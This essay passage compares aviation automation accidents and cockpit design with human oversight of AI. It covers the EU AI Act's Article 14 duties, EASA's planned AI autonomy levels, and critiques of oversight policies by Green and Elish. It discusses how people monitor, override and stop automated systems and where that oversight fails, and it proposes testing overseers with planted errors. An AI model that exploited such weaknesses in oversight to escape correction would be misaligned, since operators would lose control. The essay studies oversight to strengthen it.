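On the flight before the Lion Air accident, the same aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down, and its crew had never heard of MCAS. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, they used two switches to cut off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, trimmed the aircraft by hand, and flew on to Jakarta. The switches stopped all commands to the motor, so the crew did not need to know which function was sending them.

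Pilots can switch off automation and still be unable to undo its effects in time, as happened in three accidents. The Ethiopian crew used the same switches a few months later, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They turned the trim motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. At Nagoya, disconnecting the autopilots left the stabiliser at its limit, and at Amsterdam, disconnecting the autothrottle left the engines at idle.

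The switch also has to leave a person in charge who can do the job. An airliner without its autopilot still has two trained pilots who can fly it. Many AI systems have no such fallback, for example when they handle more cases than the staff could process or write software that nobody has read. Stopping one halfway through a task could leave the work in a state that no one understands. Even when the staff can do the work, they will gradually lose the skill if they rarely use it, as Bainbridge warned.

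Woods and Sarter objected to designs that offer only full automation or full manual control. With such designs, either the machine does the whole job without the person's knowledge, or the person takes over in the middle of a worsening situation and loses the machine's help. They thought users needed to be able to direct a machine as well as see its reasoning. Without a way to direct it, users might be able to say what was wrong with its solution and still be "powerless to influence it" except by taking over.

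The crew at Cairns switched the autopilot to heading mode, which kept the automation but let them take back the decision about direction. The captain needed to know where the aircraft should have been going, but not why the computer had misplaced the track. An AI system that accepted a new instruction just as simply and predictably would give its operator similar authority, even if its internal workings were still hard to understand.

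Designers disagree about how much final authority a person should have. In Xu's comparison, Airbus aircraft normally prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising the nose beyond 30 degrees. Boeing aircraft resist or warn the pilot at the limits of safe flight, but let the pilot exceed them in an emergency. Both manufacturers' aircraft have very low accident rates, and Xu says there is too little accident data to establish which approach is safer. Human control can be a goal in its own right, but the aviation record does not prove that more of it always improves safety.

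### What European rules ask of overseers

The European Union has written human oversight into law. *The European commitment to human-centered technology* describes its AI Act as regulating transparency, explainability and people's ability to understand and control AI systems. Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

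- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A separate article requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

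None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for most listed uses and August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Parts of Article 14 fit the flight-deck record well. It calls for both information about the system and a means of stopping it, and the phrase "a safe state" covers the condition automation leaves behind when it stops. The duty to remain aware of over-reliance is more doubtful, since telling pilots to pay closer attention did not work. Like the FAA's requirement that equipment be "predictable and unambiguous", Article 14 sets no threshold. It does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch, or how quickly.

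Article 14 does not apply directly to airliners. The Act leaves them to EU aviation law, but new aviation rules on AI have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA, which certifies aircraft in Europe, has been preparing for AI systems since 2020. Xu describes the three levels in EASA's first plan. At the lowest level, the AI assists a crew who remain in control. At the middle level, it works alongside the crew, who are still fully responsible for flying and monitoring. At the highest level, it needs no human action in normal operation, but a person supervises and has the final say. EASA expected to reach the highest level between 2029 and 2035.

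The third level would give a person the job that Bainbridge called impossible, monitoring a machine that nearly always works and taking over when it doesn't. EASA's early guidance was more cautious than its long-term plan. It covered AI that assists people and models that developers had frozen before approval, which avoided the problem of a system changing after its users have learned it. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal was a consultation and created no duties by itself.

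Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that rules like Article 14 can work as intended. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He thinks such policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable on the grounds that a person is checking it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the decision.

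A rule that gives someone responsibility without effective control can also determine who gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The operator has little control over the automated system but bears most of the moral and legal responsibility when it fails. This does not excuse every operator. The crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco could have abandoned their approaches, as their airlines' rules required. But a regulator that relies on an overseer to catch a system's mistakes should know whether a competent person in that position usually can catch them.

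Aviation researchers have already developed ways to test how well people monitor automation. They planted errors, paused a simulation to ask people what would happen next, and recorded what people looked at and how they responded. An AI provider could run similar tests with its system and the people who will oversee it, and publish the share of mistakes those people caught. Endsley recommends testing people and AI systems together under realistic conditions, and repeating the tests before each new version goes into use.
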